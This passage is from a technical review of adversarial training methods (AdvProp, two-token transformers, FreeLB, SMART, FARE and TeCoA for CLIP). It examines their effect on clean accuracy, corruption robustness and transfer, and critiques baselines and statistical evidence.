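The gradient penalty raised corruption accuracy by about 4 points, less than half of the 8.8 points gained with adversarial training. Its corruption accuracy was 78.3% in one of the paper's tables and 78.8% in another. Almost all of the penalty's gain came from the noise corruptions, and it reduced clean accuracy slightly more than adversarial training did. Kireev and colleagues conclude that gradient regularisation cannot explain the benefit of adversarial training.

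This is puzzling, because if the loss is linear enough for one-step attacks to be effective, the two methods should be similar. Perhaps a radius of 0.1 is small enough for the gradient to give a good direction but too large for an accurate estimate of how far the loss will rise. The exact form of the penalty could matter too. Comparing the methods at L2 0.01, with the penalty matched to the radius, would help separate these explanations.

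### Corrupted images after transfer

If small-radius training gave a network generally better features, its advantage on corrupted images should survive transfer to a new task. Yamada and Otani (2022), in *Does Robustness on ImageNet Transfer to Downstream Tasks?*, tested this with four of the ResNet-50 networks released by Salman and colleagues, trained at L2 radii of 0.1, 1, 3 and 5. They fine-tuned all the weights to detect objects in COCO images and to label every pixel in ADE20K images, then applied the 15 corruptions to the test images.

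On ImageNet, the network trained at 0.1 had the highest clean accuracy of the four and was the most robust to corruption. After transfer, the robustness ranking reversed, and this network's performance dropped the most on both new tasks. Yamada and Otani conclude that adversarial pretraining does not help transfer robustness to corruptions.

This result is weaker than it sounds because Yamada and Otani measure the relative drop, 1 − (performance on corrupted images ÷ performance on clean images), and the networks trained at smaller radii started from better clean performance. A detector whose score falls from 40 to 24 has a larger relative drop (40%) than one whose score falls from 30 to 19.5 (35%), but it is still better on corrupted images. In another of their experiments, fine-tuning a different network with a smaller learning rate lowered clean performance and also reduced the relative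 drop. They see this as a sign that gentler fine-tuning preserves robustness, which may be right, but it also shows that a worse model can have a smaller relative drop.

The comparison also lacks a standard network (radius 0), so it doesn't show whether training at L2 0.1 did better or worse than standard training. It shows only that L2 0.1 led to larger relative drops than L2 1, 3 or 5. The networks trained at 0.05 or below, which had no detectable loss of clean ImageNet accuracy, also remain untested.

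Fine-tuning may erase much of the robustness gained in pretraining. *Large Pretraining Datasets Don't Guarantee Robustness after Fine-Tuning in Image Classification* (2024) raises a similar concern about models pretrained on very large image datasets. Robustness seems to last better when the pretrained weights stay frozen. *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* (2025) found that when only a new final layer was trained, a network's vulnerability to attacks on ImageNet correlated strongly with its vulnerability on new datasets. That study concerns attacks rather than corruptions.

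The ImageNet-100 results of Kireev and colleagues also give little support to the idea that adversarial training produces generally better features. On drawings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet objects, the standard network and the L∞ and L2 adversarially trained networks all scored 33.2%. On photographs selected to be difficult, the adversarially trained networks did slightly worse than the standard one. On Stylized ImageNet they did 1.1 to 1.5 points better, which fits the suggestion of Utrera and colleagues that adversarial training reduces reliance on texture. So far, very small radii have shown large benefits mainly on CIFAR images, both in transfer and under corruption.

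The ImageNet networks trained at L2 radii of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.05 are public, so a more direct test would be to fine-tune them and the standard network, then compare their actual scores on corrupted images.

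## Training on clean and perturbed images together

Mixed training trains a network on both original and perturbed images. With one modification to the network, it has raised clean accuracy by about one point on ImageNet and more than two on CIFAR-10. By comparison, the largest gain in the ImageNet sweep, which trained networks only on perturbed images, was 0.29 points. But the networks that gain accuracy from mixed training are not robust, and it is unclear how much of the gain comes from the perturbations.

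The loss is a weighted average of the standard and adversarial losses:

α · L(θ, x, y) + (1 − α) · max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y)

At α = 1 this is standard training, and at α = 0 it is adversarial training. Goodfellow and colleagues set α to 0.5.

Training on a mix of clean and perturbed photographs usually lowers clean accuracy if both kinds of image share all the network's parameters. On CIFAR-10 at L∞ 2/255, Tsipras and colleagues' network trained on the mix was 2.07 points less accurate on clean images than their standard one. In *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition*, Xie, Tan and colleagues (2019) found that mixing at 4/255 on ImageNet lowered clean accuracy by 3.2 points for ResNet-50 and 1.4 points for ResNet-200.

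They blamed batch normalisation, a type of layer that rescales each feature h using its mean μ and standard deviation σ over the current batch of images. The layer then applies a scale γ and an offset b, which the network learns:

output = γ · (h − μ)/σ + b

At test time the layer uses running averages of μ and σ from training. If clean and altered images produce features with different means and spreads, the averages over the mixture suit neither kind. Xie and colleagues therefore gave the network a second, auxiliary set of normalisation layers. Each training step of their method, AdvProp, works as follows:

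1. Attack the network, using the auxiliary layers, to make an altered copy of each image in the batch.
2. Pass the clean images through the main normalisation layers and the altered copies through the auxiliary ones.
3. Add the two losses and update the weights. All the other layers learn from both kinds of image.

The auxiliary layers are discarded after training, so the perturbed images can affect the final network only through the weights trained on both kinds of image.

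### Network size and radius

Xie and colleagues tested AdvProp on EfficientNets, a family of convolutional networks ranging from the small B0 to the large B7. The table gives their percentage accuracy on ImageNet at four L∞ radii. Some of the standard accuracies are sums of two rounded figures, so they could be off by about 0.1 percentage points.

| Network | Standard | 1/255 | 2/255 | 3/255 | 4/255 | Largest gain (points) |
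|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B0 | 77.3 | 77.6 | 77.4 | 77.3 | 77.1 | 0.3 |
| B1 | 79.2 | 79.6 | 79.4 | 79.4 | 79.2 | 0.4 |
| B2 | 80.3 | 80.5 | 80.4 | 80.4 | 80.3 | 0.2 |
| B3 | 81.7 | 81.8 | 81.9 | 81.9 | 81.8 | 0.2 |
| B4 | 83.0 | 83.1 | 83.1 | 83.3 | 83.3 | 0.3 |
| B5 | 83.7 | 84.3 | 84.3 | 84.3 | 84.3 | 0.6 |
| B6 | 84.2 | 84.6 | 84.7 | 84.7 | 84.8 | 0.6 |
| B7 | 84.5 | 85.0 | 85.0 | 85.1 | 85.2 | 0.7 |

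In an unpaired comparison, B7's gain of 0.7 points is about three standard errors, and the gains for B0 through B4 are all below two. But all eight networks beat their baselines at 1/255, which would be unlikely if AdvProp had no effect.

Small networks seem to need smaller radii. B0's accuracy fell from 77.6% at 1/255 to 77.1% at 4/255, slightly below standard training, and B1 and B2 also got worse as the radius grew. Xie and colleagues suggest that small networks lack the capacity to learn from strong attacks. The evidence that large networks need larger radii is weaker, because B6 and B7 gained only 0.2 points between 1/255 and 4/255, or about 100 images. The number of attack steps also rose with the radius, from one to five, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the radius.

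These attacks were also milder than the radius suggests, because they pushed each image towards a randomly chosen wrong class instead of just away from the right one. B3 lost 3.5 points when Xie and colleagues trained it only on altered images at 4/255. ResNet-50 lost 11.94 points at that radius in Salman and colleagues' sweep, which used the usual untargeted attack. The difference in architecture may also have contributed to the gap.

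Separate normalisation layers helped large EfficientNets much less than small ones. At 4/255, they improved B0 by 0.9 points over mixed training with shared layers, but B7 by only 0.1. B7 reached 85.1% with shared layers, so almost all of its gain came without the separate layers that define AdvProp. Among ResNets, however, even the 200-layer network needed separate layers to gain anything.

### What needs to be separate

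The auxiliary layers duplicate both the batch statistics (μ and σ) and the learned parameters (γ and b). Rebuffi, Croce and Gowal tested the two separately in a ResNet-50 (*Revisiting adapters with adversarial training*). With shared statistics but two sets of γ and b, the network matched AdvProp's clean and robust accuracy. They also tried two kinds of normalisation that compute statistics for each image separately, so clean and altered images cannot distort each other's statistics. Even with these, sharing γ and b destroyed almost all robustness.

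*Towards Understanding Dual BN In Hybrid Adversarial Training* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar test with an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10. The results below are percentages at L∞ 8/255. The network uses the parameters or statistics from clean images in clean mode and those from perturbed images in robust mode. Robust accuracy is accuracy against AutoAttack, a strong set of attacks.

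| Separate for clean and altered images | Clean accuracy, clean mode | Clean accuracy, robust mode | Robust accuracy, robust mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistics only | 89.22 | 85.49 | 42.96 |
| Scale and offset only | 94.74 | 81.86 | 44.63 |
| Both | 94.91 | 82.77 | 46.19 |

Without separate scales, offsets or statistics, the network has only one mode, which scored 88.06% on clean images and 7.03% under AutoAttack. Separating the scale and offset raised clean accuracy by almost seven points, while separating the statistics raised it by about one.

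Zhang and colleagues also measured the statistics of clean and perturbed images using the same scale and offset, and found them nearly identical. This undermines the explanation of Xie and colleagues, who designed AdvProp to handle differing statistics. Zhang and colleagues argue instead that the network needs some separate parameters for each of its two tasks, clean accuracy and robustness. A network with two final layers and fully shared normalisation showed a similar split between an accurate mode and a more robust one.

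### Two tokens in a vision transformer

If the network only needs a way to tell the two tasks apart, very few separate parameters might be enough. A vision transformer turns each image patch into a list of numbers called a token, and adds a learned classification token that exchanges information with the patch tokens. Rebuffi and colleagues trained two classification tokens, one for clean images and one for altered images, and shared everything else. This added 768 parameters to a network of 86 million. Their final classifier does not read the classification token, so the token can affect the output only by changing how the network processes the patches.

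The table gives their ImageNet results as percentages, with L∞ attacks at 4/255.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 82.64 | 0 |
| Adversarial | 76.88 | 56.19 |
| Mixed, everything shared | 82.37 | 0 |
| Mixed, two tokens, clean mode | 83.56 | 0.01 |
| Mixed, two tokens, robust mode | 77.69 | 49.87 |

In clean mode, the network gained 0.92 points over standard training, almost four standard errors in an unpaired comparison. Putting slightly more weight on the perturbed images (α = 0.4) raised clean accuracy by another 0.20 points, to 83.76%, but this further gain could be chance, especially since Rebuffi and colleagues tried about ten weightings.

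Plain adversarial training at 4/255, which uses only altered images, lowered the same transformer's clean accuracy by 5.76 points. Two-token training avoids this loss in clean mode by giving up robustness, and in robust mode the network is still 4.95 points less accurate than the standard one. Intermediate mixtures of the two tokens gradually trade clean accuracy for robustness, so the two goals still conflict.

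The network with two tokens also transferred better. After full-network transfer to five datasets, including CIFAR-10 and SUN397, it averaged 88.40% when pretrained with α = 0.4, compared with 87.35% for standard pretraining and 87.29% for adversarial pretraining. With fixed features, the transformer trained only on perturbed images scored 90.95% on CIFAR-10, below the standard transformer's 96.07%. Salman and colleagues had found the opposite for ResNets at the same radius. Their large CIFAR gains may therefore depend on the architecture, though the training procedures also differed.

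### Seven smaller datasets

Rebuffi and colleagues then trained a smaller transformer from scratch on seven other datasets at four L∞ radii. RESISC-45 contains aerial and satellite images, and DMLAB contains frames from a simulated 3D environment. The table gives clean accuracy in clean mode as a percentage.

| Dataset | Standard | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.48 | 99.56 | 99.67 | 99.68 | 99.71 |
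| CIFAR-10 | 94.63 | 96.68 | 97.07 | 97.00 | 96.34 |
| CIFAR-100 | 79.21 | 80.88 | 81.02 | 80.97 | 81.27 |
| SVHN | 97.88 | 98.38 | 98.14 | 97.83 | 96.18 |
| SUN397 | 65.24 | 67.08 | 67.27 | 67.32 | 65.97 |
| RESISC-45 | 94.03 | 95.09 | 95.20 | 94.86 | 94.12 |
| DMLAB | 55.66 | 58.94 | 57.99 | 57.81 | 53.64 |

Accuracy rose on all seven datasets at radii of 1/255 and 2/255. CIFAR-10 gained 2.05 points at 1/255, which is about seven standard errors and far larger than the usual variation between seeds. At 8/255, SVHN lost 1.70 points and DMLAB lost 2.02, so a large enough radius can lower clean accuracy even with separate tokens.

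The best radius ranged from 1/255 on SVHN and DMLAB to 8/255 on MNIST and CIFAR-100. Many of the differences between neighbouring radii are too small to trust. On CIFAR-10, for example, the model trained at 2/255 classified seven more images correctly than the one trained at 4/255.

On every dataset except MNIST, a radius of 1/255 gave at least four fifths of the largest gain. A very small perturbation may be enough, but a jump this sudden could also come from something other than the perturbations, as could the ten-point transfer gain of WRN-50-4 at L2 0.01. Mixed training also passes each image through the network twice per step and adds a second token. Training with two tokens at a radius of 0, where both copies of each image are identical, would show how much these two changes contribute.

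### One-step attacks and catastrophic overfitting

When Rebuffi and colleagues replaced the two-step attack with each of two one-step attacks in training the ImageNet transformer, clean accuracy fell to 81.31% and 81.00%, more than a percentage point below standard training. Robust accuracy in robust mode fell to zero. Using five steps instead of two made almost no difference to clean accuracy.

They suspect catastrophic overfitting. If the robust mode learns to recognise one-step perturbations, those perturbations no longer raise the loss and so can't improve the shared weights. That would explain why accuracy didn't improve, but not why it fell below that of standard training. Some first-layer filters had degenerated in both one-step networks and in the two-step network that shared all its parameters. Those filters also process clean images, so the failure may have damaged the clean mode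 directly.

The second token may improve clean accuracy mainly by preventing the collapse seen in the fully shared network, in which case another way of preventing it could work as well. Results from a rival method support this. The method shares all parameters between clean and altered images, and it perturbs the image at several scales, from single pixels to large regions. In the comparison by Rebuffi and colleagues, it reached 83.14% with the same architecture, half a percentage point above standard training. *Universal Pyramid Adversarial Training for Improved ViT Performance* (2023) reports a similar gain from a version that reuses perturbations across images and trains up to 70% faster.

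One-step attacks can improve clean accuracy in mixed training. The EfficientNets at 1/255 were all trained with a one-step attack, and all improved. In *Fast AdvProp*, Mei, Han and colleagues (2022) trained a ResNet-50 with AdvProp and got 77.5% accuracy with a one-step attack and 77.0% with a five-step attack, compared with 76.2% for standard training. Their one-step radius was apparently also 1/255. The transformer's radius was four times as large, which probably explains much of the difference in results, because one-step attacks are more reliable at small radii. Training the transformer with a one-step attack at 1/255 would test this.

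Mei and colleagues ran into a related failure when they reused gradients to save time. Training accuracy reached 88.0% on altered images but only 73.3% on clean ones, which should have been easier. The network was picking up label information from the batch statistics, because the same batch was used for both the attack and the training step. Shuffling the altered images between processors fixed this.

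### Extra computation

With its default five-step attack, AdvProp needs seven times as much computation as standard training. A K-step attack requires K + 2 passes through the network for each image: K to create the perturbation, one to train on the altered copy and one to train on the original. Mei and colleagues compared several amounts of training computation for ResNet-50 on ImageNet.

| Training | Epochs | Relative cost | Clean accuracy (%) |
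|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 105 | 1 | 76.2 |
| AdvProp, five steps | 105 | 7 | 77.0 |
| AdvProp, one step | 105 | 3 | 77.5 |
| AdvProp, five steps | 15 | 1 | 66.8 |
| AdvProp, one step | 35 | 1 | 73.9 |
| Fast AdvProp | 87 | 1 | 76.5 |

With equal compute, AdvProp with five attack steps was 9.4 points worse than standard training, and AdvProp with one step was 2.3 points worse. This comparison is harsh, because 15 epochs is too few to train a ResNet-50 well by any method. Giving standard training three or seven times as many epochs would be more informative, because it would show whether the extra compute could produce the same gain without altered images.

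Mei and colleagues reduce the computation with Fast AdvProp, which perturbs only a fifth of the images and also uses the gradients from the attack to update the weights. It gained 0.3 points with ResNet-50 and ResNet-152, and nothing with ResNet-101. Both gains are only about one standard error, so there is no clear benefit to clean accuracy when the amount of computation is equal. The newer training methods in *ResNet strikes back* improved a ResNet-50 far more, so someone with extra computation could probably use it better elsewhere.

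However, computation alone does not explain the transformer's gain. The fully shared network was trained with the same two-step attack and on as many images, yet it scored 1.19 points lower than the network with two tokens. But because the shared network also had the filter damage, this comparison doesn't rule out a benefit from longer standard training.

### Weak baselines

The measured gain in clean accuracy also depends on how well the standard network was trained. Using 18-layer ResNets on CIFAR-10, Kireev and colleagues reported 94.7% accuracy for AdvProp and 95.1% for standard training, while Zhang and colleagues reported 94.91% for AdvProp and 94.0% for standard training. AdvProp looks slightly harmful in the first study and helpful in the second mainly because the standard networks differ by 1.1 points, while the AdvProp networks differ by only 0.2.

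Neither comparison is ideal. Zhang and colleagues trained their standard network for a different experiment and did not present it as a matched baseline. Kireev and colleagues chose AdvProp's radius for its accuracy on corrupted images, and a different radius might have given better clean accuracy. The 0.4-point loss they measured is 1.3 standard errors, so it could be due to chance, but they would have been very unlikely to measure such a loss if the true effect at that radius were a two-point gain.

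The two-point gain on CIFAR-10 came from a transformer trained from scratch. As Rebuffi and colleagues point out, transformers do worse than convolutional networks on small datasets without pretraining, so theirs had more room to improve with any method that reduces overfitting. Still, its 97.07% accuracy is also higher than that of both standard ResNets, so the weak baseline cannot be the whole explanation. When the researchers pretrained a larger transformer on ImageNet and then fine-tuned it on CIFAR-10, the baseline was much stronger and mixed pretraining added only 0.41 points, raising accuracy from 98.68% to 99.09%.

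On ImageNet, more of the gain remains when the baseline is strong. The standard transformer had trained for 300 epochs with heavy data augmentation. Xie and colleagues also tested AdvProp with and without AutoAugment, a set of automatically chosen image transformations. At 4/255, AdvProp improved EfficientNet-B7 by 0.9 points without AutoAugment and by 0.7 points with it. The smaller B0 gained 0.3 points without AutoAugment but lost 0.2 with it. Perturbed images seem to add to the benefit of ordinary augmentation in a large network but only substitute for it in a small one.

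### Methods from 2025

Some newer methods use clean images to improve robust models. *Deep Positive-Negative Prototypes for Adversarially Robust Discriminative Prototypical Learning* (2025) trains on clean and perturbed images in two branches. The method learns a typical representation of each class from the clean images and pulls the features of perturbed images towards it. The paper reports that the average of clean accuracy and accuracy under AutoAttack improved by 0.91 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.05 on CIFAR-100. This average can rise even if clean accuracy falls, so it is weak evidence of how the method affects clean accuracy.

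*Revisiting the Relationship between Adversarial and Clean Training* (2025) attributes part of that loss in clean accuracy to features that adversarial training has difficulty learning. It changes the training labels to make the task easier, and reports higher clean and robust accuracy than related techniques. The improvements reported for both methods are over other robust models, so measuring the remaining loss would require a comparison with a standard network that has the same architecture and training budget.

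## Text models and image-text models

Adversarial training has raised the accuracy of language models on ordinary text, but it has mostly lowered the performance of CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, on ordinary images. In both cases, researchers fine-tuned a pretrained model.

### Changing embeddings instead of words

Unlike a pixel, which can change by half a grey level, a word can only be replaced with another word, and this may change the correct label. Because meaning depends on context, people would have to check that each altered sentence kept its label. In *FreeLB*, Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2019) avoid this problem by altering embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words or pieces of words in a language model's first layer. These numbers can change by any amount, and the gradient of the loss gives the most harmful direction, as it does for pixels. According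 to *Improving Generalization Robustness of Multimodal RLVR* (2026), the drawback is that an altered embedding need not correspond to any real text. This matters little if the aim is better accuracy on ordinary text.

In FreeLB, the radius ε limits the L2 length of the whole change δ to an input's embeddings. The algorithm handles each batch as follows:

1. Start from a random δ, which has a length of about 0.58ε.
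2. Run the network on the altered embeddings and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to both the parameters and δ.
3. Add 1/K of the parameter gradient to a running total.
4. Move δ a distance α along its own gradient, and shrink it to length ε if it has become longer.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until they have run K times, then update the parameters once with the total.

Ordinary PGD training computes similar gradients at each attack step but trains only on the final altered input. FreeLB trains on the random starting point and the K − 1 points after it. When K is 2, half of each update comes from an input with random noise and half from an input altered by a one-step attack.

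### Scores with and without FreeLB

Zhu and colleagues tested FreeLB on GLUE, a set of nine language-understanding tasks. The table gives results for the pretrained model RoBERTa-large on the development sets of eight of them. The scores are percentage accuracies, except for CoLA and STS-B, where they are correlations multiplied by 100.

| Task | Training examples | Radius (L2) | K | Standard | FreeLB | Gain |
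|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI (does one sentence imply another?) | 393,000 | 0.2 | 2 | 90.2 | 90.61 | 0.4 |
| QQP (are two questions equivalent?) | 364,000 | 0.45 | 2 | 92.2 | 92.60 | 0.4 |
| QNLI (does a sentence answer a question?) | 108,000 | 0.15 | 2 | 94.7 | 94.98 | 0.3 |
| SST-2 (is a review positive?) | 67,000 | 0.6 | 2 | 96.56 | 96.79 | 0.2 |
| CoLA (is a sentence grammatical?) | 8,500 | 0.2 | 3 | 67.57 | 71.12 | 3.6 |
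| STS-B (how similar are two sentences?) | 7,000 | 0.3 | 3 | 92.20 | 92.67 | 0.5 |
| MRPC (are two sentences paraphrases?) | 3,700 | 0.4 | 3 | 90.69 | 91.42 | 0.7 |
| RTE (does one text imply another?) | 2,500 | 0.15 | 3 | 85.61 | 88.13 | 2.5 |

The FreeLB scores are medians of five runs. The gain of 3.6 on CoLA is much larger than the variation between seeds. The gain of 2.5 points on RTE is less certain because it amounts to seven more correct answers on a development set of 277 examples. The two largest gains came on tasks with few training examples, which fits the finding of Tsipras and colleagues that adversarial training helps most when data is scarce.

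These scores are biased towards FreeLB because Zhu and colleagues chose the radius, step size and number of steps separately for each task and reported only the best combination. On the hidden test sets, which are a fairer check, FreeLB raised the overall GLUE score of BERT-base, a smaller pretrained model, from 78.3 to 79.4. Accuracy rose by 1.1 and 1.2 points on MNLI's two test sets, each about two standard errors in an unpaired comparison, but fell from 84.8% to 83.5% on MRPC. For RoBERTa-large, an ensemble of seven networks per task raised the overall score from 88.5 to 88.8.

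The gain also depends on the baseline. On the development set of CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions, FreeLB scored 1.25 points higher than the standard network that Zhu and colleagues trained, but only 0.38 points higher than the result RoBERTa's developers reported. On the test set, it beat the developers' result by 0.1 points.

Zhu and colleagues don't report results for training on random noise alone, so it is hard to measure how much the attack contributes. On QQP, two other kinds of adversarial training, including ordinary PGD, scored 92.49% and 92.48%, so most of the gain there doesn't depend on how FreeLB combines gradients.

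### SMART and larger models

Jiang, He and colleagues (2019), in *SMART*, keep the standard loss on unaltered embeddings and add a penalty for changes in the model's output:

L(θ, x, y) + λ · max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of D(f(x + δ), f(x))

Here f is the model's output and D measures how much two outputs differ. The method also limits how much the model's predictions can change at each update.

BERT-base improved on all eight GLUE tasks compared when trained with embedding perturbations of L∞ radius 0.00001. Its development score rose from 84.5% to 85.6% on MNLI, from 54.7 to 59.1 on CoLA and from 63.5% to 71.2% on RTE. The comparison changed both the loss and the update rule, so the perturbations may account for only part of the gain.

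The gains extend to somewhat larger models, but they can be small. Zhu and colleagues applied FreeLB to ALBERT-xxlarge, a stronger model than RoBERTa-large on most of these tasks. Every median score rose, with gains of 0.1 points on both MNLI and SST-2 and 1.7 points on CoLA. The scores without FreeLB came from ALBERT's developers, so the training settings may not match exactly.

There is less evidence from recent years. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, concludes that FreeLB improves generalisation in most scenarios, but it summarises earlier work. *HABIB_TAZ at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) describes an entry in a competition on judging logic independently of content. With a base-size model, a combination that included FreeLB scored 57.53, the same as one with a consistency loss that needs less computation. The team then left FreeLB out when training its large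 model because of the extra computation.

Perturbing the text itself may also help. *Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions* (2025) reports that language models trained on heavily altered instructions tended to do better even on ordinary prompts. The alterations were not adversarial, so this result does not show that attacking embeddings would have the same effect.

For large language models, embedding attacks are now mainly used in training to make models resist prompts designed to produce harmful answers. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Birrell and colleagues, 2026) builds on these methods. Resisting such prompts would not imply better performance on ordinary ones, and it is unclear whether FreeLB's gains carry over to models of this size.

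### Why embedding radii and pixel radii are not comparable

Pixel values have a fixed range, so a radius of 1/255 is always one grey level, but embeddings have no fixed scale. If we multiplied every embedding by ten and adjusted the next layer to compensate, the network would give the same outputs, but a radius of 0.2 would allow only a tenth as much relative change.

The scale of the embeddings can also change during fine-tuning. FreeLB trains them along with the other parameters and does not normalise them, so training could weaken the attack by making the embeddings larger.

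FreeLB's radius covers the whole input, so its effect on each number also depends on the length of the text. For 50 word pieces in RoBERTa-large, each with 1,024 numbers, a change with an L2 norm of 0.2 spread evenly moves each number by about 0.0009. The same radius spread evenly over an ImageNet image moves each pixel value by about 0.0005, an eighth of a grey level. Embeddings have no equivalent unit, so it would be more useful to compare the radius with the distance from a word's embedding to the nearest other word's.

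For 50 word pieces in BERT-base, SMART's radius allows perturbations with an L2 length of up to about 0.002, roughly 75 to 300 times smaller than the FreeLB radii in the table. The two methods therefore produced gains at very different radii. But Zhu and colleagues give only the best radius for each task, so their results do not show at what radius accuracy would begin to fall, or whether a much smaller one would work as well.

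### Fine-tuning CLIP at 2/255 and 4/255

CLIP produces embeddings with an image encoder and a text encoder. To classify an image, it compares the image's embedding with those of captions such as "a photo of a dog" and assigns the label from the closest caption. This is called zero-shot classification because CLIP needs no training on the dataset being classified. Its image encoder also supplies the visual input for systems such as LLaVA, which answers questions about images.

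Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, compared two ways of adversarially fine-tuning the image encoder. The earlier method, TeCoA, trains on altered ImageNet images and their labels, so that each image's embedding moves towards the caption for its class. Their own method, FARE, uses the same images without labels. With φ for the encoder and φ₀ for the original CLIP encoder, its loss for an image x is

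max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of ‖φ(x + δ) − φ₀(x)‖²

FARE therefore trains the encoder to give an altered image the embedding that the original CLIP gave the unaltered one.

The table gives results on unaltered images for ViT-L/14, a large version of the encoder. The first two columns are zero-shot accuracies, though ImageNet is no longer a true zero-shot test after fine-tuning. The last four columns are scores from the seven-billion-parameter version of LLaVA. The caption scores measure agreement with human captions and can exceed 100, while the question scores are percentages.

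| Encoder | ImageNet | Average of 13 other datasets | COCO captions | Flickr30k captions | VQAv2 questions | TextVQA questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 74.9 | 73.1 | 115.5 | 77.5 | 74.5 | 37.1 |
| FARE, 2/255 | 74.2 | 67.0 | 109.9 | 71.1 | 71.7 | 31.9 |
| FARE, 4/255 | 70.4 | 61.1 | 102.4 | 61.6 | 68.3 | 27.6 |
| TeCoA, 2/255 | 80.2 | 60.0 | 98.4 | 57.1 | 66.9 | 24.1 |
| TeCoA, 4/255 | 75.2 | 54.2 | 88.3 | 48.6 | 63.2 | 20.7 |

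At 2/255, FARE lowered accuracy by only 0.7 points on ImageNet but by an average of 6.1 points on the other datasets. Among these, accuracy rose from 83.3% to 84.8% on Caltech-101 but fell from 62.6% to 25.4% on EuroSAT, a set of satellite images. Without EuroSAT, the average drop would be about 3.3 points.

A larger language model did not make up for the changed encoder. With FARE at 2/255, the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA lost 7.2 points on COCO captions and 2.9 on VQAv2, slightly more than the smaller version did.

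### Separating the labels from the radius

TeCoA at 2/255 raised ImageNet accuracy by 5.3 points, but the gain more likely came from the labels than from the small radius. CLIP had never trained on ImageNet's particular classes, and FARE, which used the same images and radius without labels, did not raise accuracy.

TeCoA, the labelled method, also did more damage on the 13 other datasets, where it scored 7.0 points below FARE at 2/255 and 6.9 below at 4/255. Doubling the radius lowered the average by 5.8 points with TeCoA and 5.9 with FARE. The choice of method and the radius therefore seem to have had separate effects of similar size.

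Schlarmann and colleagues give two reasons for TeCoA's losses. It adjusts image embeddings only against the captions of ImageNet's classes, which can distort how they relate to all other captions. It also compares only the directions of embeddings, so their lengths, which LLaVA uses, can change freely. On unaltered ImageNet images, the average squared distance from the original embedding was 236.9 for TeCoA at 2/255 and 32.7 for FARE.

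FARE and TeCoA also need different baselines at radius 0. FARE's loss is already zero for the original encoder when ε = 0, so the original CLIP is a fair baseline. TeCoA at radius 0 would be ordinary fine-tuning on labelled images, which can itself lower accuracy on other datasets. *Pre-trained Model Guided Fine-Tuning for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness* (2024) includes this control on TinyImageNet, where fine-tuning on unaltered images also generally lowered zero-shot accuracy. Comparing TeCoA with the original CLIP therefore overstates how much the perturbations lower accuracy.

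Training settings can outweigh the effect of a small radius on clean accuracy. Schlarmann and colleagues retrained TeCoA at 1/255 on the smaller encoder ViT-B/32. Their version scored 70.3% on ImageNet, about eight points above CLIP's 62.2%. The original TeCoA network, trained at the same radius, scored 54.6%, almost eight points below CLIP.

### Newer methods for CLIP

More recent work tries to keep more of what CLIP learned in pretraining. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (Xing, Wang and colleagues, 2026) replaces labelled ImageNet with a million images and captions from the web, and trains with CLIP's original matching objective. It reports that penalising changes in the image embeddings improves clean accuracy and penalising changes in the predictions improves robustness. *Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models* (2026) also limits how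 far the image embeddings drift, using the text encoder's responses to set a separate constraint for each image.

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Double Visual Defense*, go further and use adversarial training during pretraining. They trained their model, ΔCLIP, on a large web dataset with a mixture of original and generated captions. The table compares it with FARE and three standard models. ImageNet-A contains photographs selected to be difficult. The last two columns show how well each model finds the image for a caption or the caption for an image.

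| Model | ImageNet | ImageNet-A | ObjectNet | COCO, find image | COCO, find caption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP L/14 | 75.5 | 70.8 | 68.9 | 36.5 | 56.4 |
| CLIP L/14, larger images | 76.6 | 77.5 | 71.7 | 37.1 | 58.0 |
| OpenCLIP L/14, other web data | 72.8 | 46.5 | 59.9 | 43.0 | 59.7 |
| FARE L/14, 2/255 | 74.5 | 40.6 | 53.4 | 38.6 | 53.6 |
| FARE L/14, 4/255 | 70.8 | 23.7 | 43.9 | 34.2 | 45.9 |
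| ΔCLIP H/14, larger images | 74.8 | 46.1 | 63.3 | 49.2 | 68.4 |

Wang and colleagues describe the loss in clean performance as little to none. The table supports this for ImageNet and for matching images with captions, but on ImageNet-A, ΔCLIP scored 31.4 points below the CLIP model that uses larger images. Adversarial training may not have caused that gap, since OpenCLIP, a standard model trained on different data, scored almost the same as ΔCLIP. ΔCLIP also uses a larger encoder and different captions, so the table does not isolate the effect of adversarial pretraining on clean performance.

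FARE provides a cleaner comparison because it starts from CLIP L/14. At a radius of 2/255, it lost one point on ImageNet and 30.2 on ImageNet-A, but gained 2.1 points at retrieving COCO images. That gain cannot come from labels, since FARE uses none. At 4/255, the retrieval gain became a loss of 2.3 points.

### The cost of one grey level

Schlarmann and colleagues also used FARE on ViT-B/32 at 1/255, the smallest pixel radius in their experiments. The table shows how many percentage points of clean accuracy both encoders lost relative to the original CLIP.

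| Encoder and radius | ImageNet cost | Average cost, 13 other datasets | Average cost per grey level |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32, 1/255 | 0.1 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| ViT-B/32, 4/255 | 11.1 | 15.5 | 3.9 |
| ViT-L/14, 2/255 | 0.7 | 6.1 | 3.1 |
| ViT-L/14, 4/255 | 4.5 | 12.0 | 3.0 |

On ImageNet, the loss of clean accuracy is almost zero at the smaller radius and then rises steeply. On the other datasets, the loss is already clear at the smaller radius and grows roughly in proportion to the radius. This is probably because FARE preserves the embeddings only for ImageNet images. A radius that seems harmless on the images used for fine-tuning can therefore reduce accuracy on other datasets.

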